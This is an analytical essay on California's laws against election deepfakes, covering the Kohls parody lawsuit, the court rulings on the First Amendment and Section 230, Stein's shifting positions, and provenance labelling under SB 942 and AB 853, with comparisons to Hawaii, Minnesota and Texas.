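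Two other critics, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, took a firmer position in 2025, writing that the law protects parody whether or not a person gets the joke. They are right that one confused viewer should not make a joke illegal. But if reasonable viewers in general would take a damaging parody as fact, its maker can be liable for defamation, so the audience's understanding does matter.

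### The reply from Newsom's office

Newsom's office said the law did not ban satire and only required people to disclose their use of AI, Fortune (2024) reported when Kohls sued. After the injunction, Newsom's spokesperson Izzy Gardon said satire "remains alive and well in California", according to Fortune (2024).

This accurately described the text of AB 2839, which exempted parodists who used the prescribed label. It was less accurate about what would happen to Kohls, who could either cover his video with text or risk a suit for damages from anyone who saw it. It was also hard to reconcile with Newsom's July post, in which he said that an advertisement like Kohls's should be illegal and did not mention labels.

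Pellerin later tried to make the exemption more generous. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), her new bill would have exempted any content that a reasonable person would understand as satire and required a label only on the rest. For videos, the label's text would have been at least 4% of the display's height or width, whichever was less, so it would no longer have filled the screen.

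This rule was clearer but not much wider, because AB 2839 already applied only to media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, which excludes a clip understood to be parody. The bill would still have required labels on the realistic satire that was in dispute. The committee's staff doubted the change would be enough, because the bill still placed conditions on parody.

### Four cases

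The table compares Stein's examples with AB 2839 by applying both to the same four fakes. Each fake is assumed to appear within the statute's time limits and without a label on screen.

| Fake | Stein's examples | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall in Biden's voice giving false polling places | Dangerous | Illegal only if also likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in a result |
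| Elections official admitting that voting machines can be hacked | Dangerous | Illegal if realistic, connected with a California election and likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result |
| Biden falling down the stairs of Air Force One | "Playful", a word Stein then withdrew | Illegal if realistic and likely to hurt a candidate |
| Kohls's Harris video | Not discussed; closest to the Biden fall | Disputed |

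Of the examples, only the fake official fits the statute well. AB 2839 fit the robocall awkwardly, but California may not have needed it for that case. The California Assembly Committee on Elections noted that state law already prohibited distributing false information about when and where to vote. That law applies regardless of how the message was made, so it would have covered a cloned voice.

The fake clip of Biden falling is harder to classify. Many voters were worried about his age, so a convincing clip could have hurt his prospects, in which case AB 2839 would have prohibited it. Its maker could have claimed the satire exemption by adding the label, but it is not obvious that a clip showing only a man falling down some stairs "constitutes satire or parody". The fake that Stein first thought of as playful might therefore have had a weaker claim to the exemption than Kohls's video, which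 had a script full of jokes.

California never settled on whether the law covered the Harris video. In 2024 its lawyers told the court that a voter could have concluded the video was real, which would have brought it within the law. In 2025 they argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' parodies because these did not purport to be authentic records, but at the hearing they would not commit to a position on the Harris video.

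Mendez decided that AB 2839 covered the video, but part of his reasoning is weak. He wrote that content needed only to appear authentic "in some respect", and treated the cloned voice as enough. But the statute applied only if a reasonable person would mistake the content for an authentic record. Someone can find a voice perfectly lifelike and still realise that Harris would not describe herself in those words. Read carefully, the statute probably allowed the video. Kohls would still have had to defend a lawsuit to find out, and that prospect is enough to discourage most people from posting a joke.

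### When a deceptive fake is called satire

People who are not joking can also exploit an exemption for satire. Someone could post the video of Stein's fake elections official with a laughing emoji in the caption, wait for others to share it without the emoji, and call it satire when challenged. Under both California laws, the maker's claim was not enough because the content had to actually be satire or parody, but someone still had to decide whether it was.

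AB 2839's label requirement would have helped to separate people who want to deceive voters from most satirists, because deceivers will not usually write on a video that it is fake. Nobody would have had to judge whether a clip was funny. This is a better argument for the label than the one Newsom's office made. But the label required honest satirists to give up control of their work because other people might lie about theirs.

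AB 2839 would have placed its burden better if it had required intent to deceive, the feature that best explains Stein's examples. The same file can be a joke when one person posts it and a deception when another passes it off as real. The law's malice requirement could not separate those two people, because both know the video is fake. A requirement of intent to deceive could, and California's 2019 law had something close to one. Intent is hard to prove, especially against anonymous accounts, and a plaintiff would rarely prove it before election day. The requirement would not have saved AB 2839 on its own, since Mendez held that intent to deceive voters does not remove First Amendment protection. But it would have given Kohls a defence that did not require him to cover his video with a label.

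## What the court losses changed, and what they did not

On 5 August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, overrode AB 2655. The ruling did not depend on satire or on how far the First Amendment protects lies.

### Why Section 230 overrode AB 2655

X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee had by then joined Kohls in the case. They argued that AB 2655 would chill political speech and treat platforms as the publishers of their users' content (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California replied to the free speech argument that the deepfakes were unprotected lies causing "specific tangible harms", but whether content causes harm makes no difference under Section 230.

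The Section 230 argument has four steps:

1. The statute covers content that someone other than the platform provides. Users post election deepfakes, so it covers them.
2. Nobody may treat the platform as the publisher of that content. Publishers decide what to run, change or leave out, so a law that makes a platform answer for those decisions treats it as a publisher.
3. AB 2655 told platforms to remove or label certain posts, and let candidates and officials sue if they did not.
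4. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so California could not enforce AB 2655.

The law failed even though it ruled out damages, because a platform that lost in court would still have had to take down a user's post it had decided to leave up. A narrower definition of deepfakes would not have helped either. Even a law covering only provable fraud would fail for the same reason if it held platforms responsible for what users post.

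Mendez left the First Amendment claims against AB 2655 undecided, as judges usually do with constitutional questions when a statute settles the case, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025).

The op-ed's claim that the law was narrow enough would have been hard to defend in court. In *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, the law professor Goldman (2024) thought that AB 2655 shared many of AB 2839's constitutional flaws, above all the vague and overbroad range of content it targeted. Goldman is probably right about the content, because the two laws defined it in much the same way. But AB 2655 lacked AB 2839's requirement that parodists label their work, which was one of the features Mendez disliked most.

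### Stein on Section 230

Stein knew about this obstacle before legislators introduced the bill. In January 2024 he told KQED that Section 230 "takes a whole set of tools off the table". He explained that a state could encourage platforms to moderate or fact-check posts but could not hold them accountable for disinformation. The next month Berman introduced AB 2655, a bill sponsored by CITED that was meant to hold platforms accountable.

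In June 2024, Stein gave a practical reason for the bill on *Speech Matters*, a podcast from the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2024). California's 2019 law let people pursue whoever had made a deepfake. Stein said doing so could take weeks or months, by which time millions of people would have seen the post and other users would have copied and reworked it. He called this "whack-a-mole" and wanted platforms to stop deepfakes "on the front end". He also called Section 230 "one of the original sins in the field", but did not explain how a state could require platforms to do this while that law remained in force.

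AB 2655 differed somewhat from what Stein described. In their op-ed, Berman and Stein call it a "front-end solution", but platforms had to act only after a report, and a popular fake can reach most of its audience within the 72 hours they were allowed. Stein also told the podcast that the rules should cover only content that platforms could identify easily and automatically, so that they would not take down too much. Platforms could not apply AB 2655's tests for satire and likely harm that way.

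The January remark is therefore hard to reconcile with the bill. Stein may have thought that a law without damages had a chance, or that the problem was serious enough to justify the legal risk. He told the podcast that CITED was "entering some new territory", though he was talking about the First Amendment.

### Did Stein's position change?

The op-ed was not Stein's only constitutional argument. On the June 2024 podcast he made one alone, with a more explicit test than he had given KQED. He said that a ban on deepfakes could respect the First Amendment if it met several conditions:

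- It must not depend on the speaker's perspective.
- It should cover only deepfakes of candidates, elections officials and elected officials.
- The fakes must be reasonably likely to deceive voters, and to affect the outcome or prevent people from voting.
- It should apply only for a limited time around an election.

Stein added that CITED was talking to the ACLU and the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on voting and democracy, and was accepting amendments. AB 2839 did not end up meeting all of these conditions. It covered harm to a candidate's reputation even if the election's outcome was never in doubt, and Mendez found that it discriminated by viewpoint, which Stein had said a ban must not do.

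Stein's last dated statement on the laws before the 2 October 2024 injunction came when Newsom signed AB 2655. In *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, from the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, Stein blamed a "laissez faire approach to social media regulation" for serious social problems and said California would not repeat the mistake with AI.

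Little is on record from after the injunction. In March 2025 a working group appointed by Newsom published a draft report on advanced AI. Stein, then chair of CITED, told CalMatters in a written statement that California "must act and act now". He also discussed the group's work with KCBS radio that year.

On 23 June 2025 Stein and CITED adviser David Evan Harris published *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025), an article on the final report. They argued that people injured by AI products should be able to hold the companies liable. They listed AI disinformation among the harms already happening and supported AB 853, a bill requiring platforms to label AI-generated content.

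Two weeks later, on 8 July, Stein spoke on a panel in Sacramento, recorded in Capitol Weekly's *California and AI* (2025). When an audience member asked about Section 230, he said the law had been a mistake from the beginning and "desperately needs to be reformed".

Stein did not mention AB 2655, AB 2839, the injunction or the First Amendment in the written statement, the article or the panel. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the August 2025 rulings.

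| Subject | Before the injunction | After the injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on election deepfakes | Possible if narrow and temporary (June 2024) | No statement |
| Labels | Favoured (January and June 2024) | Supported AB 853 (June 2025) |
| Platform duties | Section 230 limits them (January 2024); platforms should stop deepfakes early (June 2024) | Section 230 needs reform (July 2025) |
| Free speech | A narrow ban can comply; labels raise no concern (June 2024) | No statement |

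Stein's later statements add an explicit call to reform Section 230 and an argument for making AI companies liable for injuries. Neither looks like a reaction to losing in court. Stein was already calling Section 230 an original sin in June 2024, and he called for its reform four weeks before Mendez relied on Section 230. The liability argument extends a comparison he had been making since January 2024, that society should regulate technology companies as it regulates airlines or drug makers.

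Stein's silence about bans is only weak evidence that he had given up on them, because the working group's report was about advanced AI in general and nobody on the panel asked him about the two laws. He continued to support labels.

### Provenance data and platform labels

Stein had favoured a different remedy since the KQED interview, and it does not require anybody to take a post down. It depends on provenance data, which is information embedded in a media file that shows which tool made or altered it. Stein took the idea from the European Union's AI Act, then still in preparation. It works as follows:

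1. An AI company builds its tool so that every image, video or audio file it produces carries hidden data about its origin.
2. When someone uploads the file, the platform's software reads the data.
3. The platform adds a label on or near the post, telling viewers that the content is synthetic.

Stein preferred hidden data to visible watermarks, which people can remove or misuse. He agreed with the KQED host's suggestion that the information should appear without viewers having to click on anything.

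Stein used "watermark" and "metadata" almost interchangeably, but these two kinds of hidden data differ in how well they survive copying. Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it. An invisible watermark alters the picture or sound itself and is more likely to survive. Neither helps if the forger uses a tool that adds neither. Labels would therefore identify many casual fakes but miss some of the most carefully planned ones. Viewers who get used to labels may also be more inclined to trust a fake without one.

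The remedy avoids most of the free speech problems that defeated AB 2839. The post stays up, and nobody has to decide whether it is a joke, whom it might harm or what its maker intended. The rule does not single out political speech, because it can cover fakes of cats as well as senators. The platform's label also sits outside the parodist's work, unlike AB 2839's parody label, which could fill the screen.

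Stein was too confident when he told the podcast that there are "no First Amendment concerns" with labelling fake content as fake. A law that makes a platform publish a label compels speech, and in 2025 Mendez applied strict scrutiny to compelled statements of fact outside commerce. A court could be more lenient towards a short, factual notice about how somebody made a file, but Stein's side cannot count on that.

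Parodists may object to a label beside their work as well as one inside it. Kohls's Harris video is still on YouTube with the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. However, California did not order that notice, and the First Amendment applies only when the government compels a label.

The amount of data a rule requires also matters. Stein said the data could show when and where someone made a file, and at one point he included the maker's identity. The Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets, so a rule that exposed who made a video would create a new problem that naming only the tool would avoid.

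### What California enacted

One of CITED's 2024 bills would have required both the hidden data and the platform labels, as Stein described on the podcast. It did not become law that year, but California has since adopted most of the idea in two other laws:

- SB 942, passed in 2024, has required large AI companies since August 2026 to embed provenance data that detection tools can read.
- AB 853, passed in 2025, will require large online platforms to show users provenance data from 2027, and cameras and other recording devices to include it by default from 2028.

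A 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and showing both labels online. Labelling real recordings partly makes up for the fakes that forgers leave unlabelled, because a supposed news clip with no camera data would start to look suspicious.

AB 853 also prohibits websites from offering AI systems that do not add permanent or hard-to-remove disclosures, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. CITED sponsored the bill, and Newsom signed it in October 2025. In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*, written for CITED, Liebert and Harris (2025) welcomed the bill but said it was too early for a "victory lap".

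AB 853 could still conflict with Section 230. AB 2655 also contained a labelling duty, which was struck down with the rest of the law. But AB 2655 required platforms to judge whether a post was deceptive, while AB 853 requires them to pass on information already in the file. The argument that the law treats platforms as publishers is therefore much weaker for AB 853, though a platform could still argue that the choice to add a label is its own.

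### The appeals

California appealed both rulings to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In January 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta asked it to reinstate AB 2655, MediaPost reported. X replied that Section 230 protects every decision to edit, remove or post what users provide. The Babylon Bee, Rumble and Kohls also invoked the First Amendment, arguing in part that California had not proved that the targeted content had ever deceived "a single voter".

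Their brief gives the Ninth Circuit a chance to decide the question that Mendez left open, but if the court agrees with him about Section 230, it can leave that question undecided. If it disagrees, the free speech claims return to the case, and a court could finally rule on Stein's argument for AB 2655.

In Minnesota, Kohls and a Republican state legislator challenged a similar law. Judge Laura Provinzino denied a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit heard their appeal on 22 October 2025, according to Haynes Boone. The denial was not a finding that the law is constitutional. X sued separately over the Minnesota law, and Provinzino let its Section 230 claim proceed but put its constitutional claims on hold pending the Eighth Circuit appeal.

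### Hawaii's law

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a case brought by the Babylon Bee. The law banned distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people vote. It carried criminal and civil penalties and applied from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months. Distributors could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, which in a video had to be at least as large as any other text.

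Park's reasoning closely resembled Mendez's, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. She held that a mere risk of harm did not bring the law within the exceptions for defamation and fraud. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess how risky their own posts were.

The evidence on less restrictive alternatives was worse for Hawaii than it had been for California. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy makes people more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it costs more than a ban. Park responded by quoting the Supreme Court's statement that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

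With the Hawaii ruling, a second federal judge had rejected the approach, so California could not blame its loss on one judge's unusual views. But Hawaii's law was harsher than California's AB 2839 and applied for longer, so its defeat is weak evidence of how a much narrower law would fare in court.

### Narrower laws and the 2026 elections

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) report in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that thirty-one states had election deepfake laws by November 2026. They contrast California's law with a 2019 Texas law that covers only fabricated videos made to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence a result, and distributed within 30 days of an election. The Texas law is still in force, though nobody has challenged it as seriously as Kohls challenged AB 2839.

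Powers Gardner and Cleland would rather punish specific conduct, such as impersonating candidates or lying about how to vote, whatever technology people use. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire show that this can be difficult. Prosecutors charged the consultant behind them under existing laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every state charge. His lawyers had argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Federal regulators fined him $6 million under rules on falsifying caller ID. Existing law therefore gave voters some protection, but Stein had some reason to think it had gaps.

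California lawmakers were again seeking safeguards against fraudulent deepfakes in August 2026, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). It was unclear whether a federal proposal would cover a video that Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, had disclosed was AI-generated.

Campaigns across the country had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, and Republican groups were responsible for about 80% of the messages, as Amos (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to deceive anyone, including one that showed Hilton as a gladiator.

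In a case from the June primary, Los Angeles County's registrar reported that AI had been used to manipulate public footage of ballot counting to support fraud claims, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland. Stein had warned about this kind of false evidence on the 2024 podcast, such as a fake video of an official tampering with votes. AB 853's platform labels, the remedy he had supported longest, were still months from taking effect.
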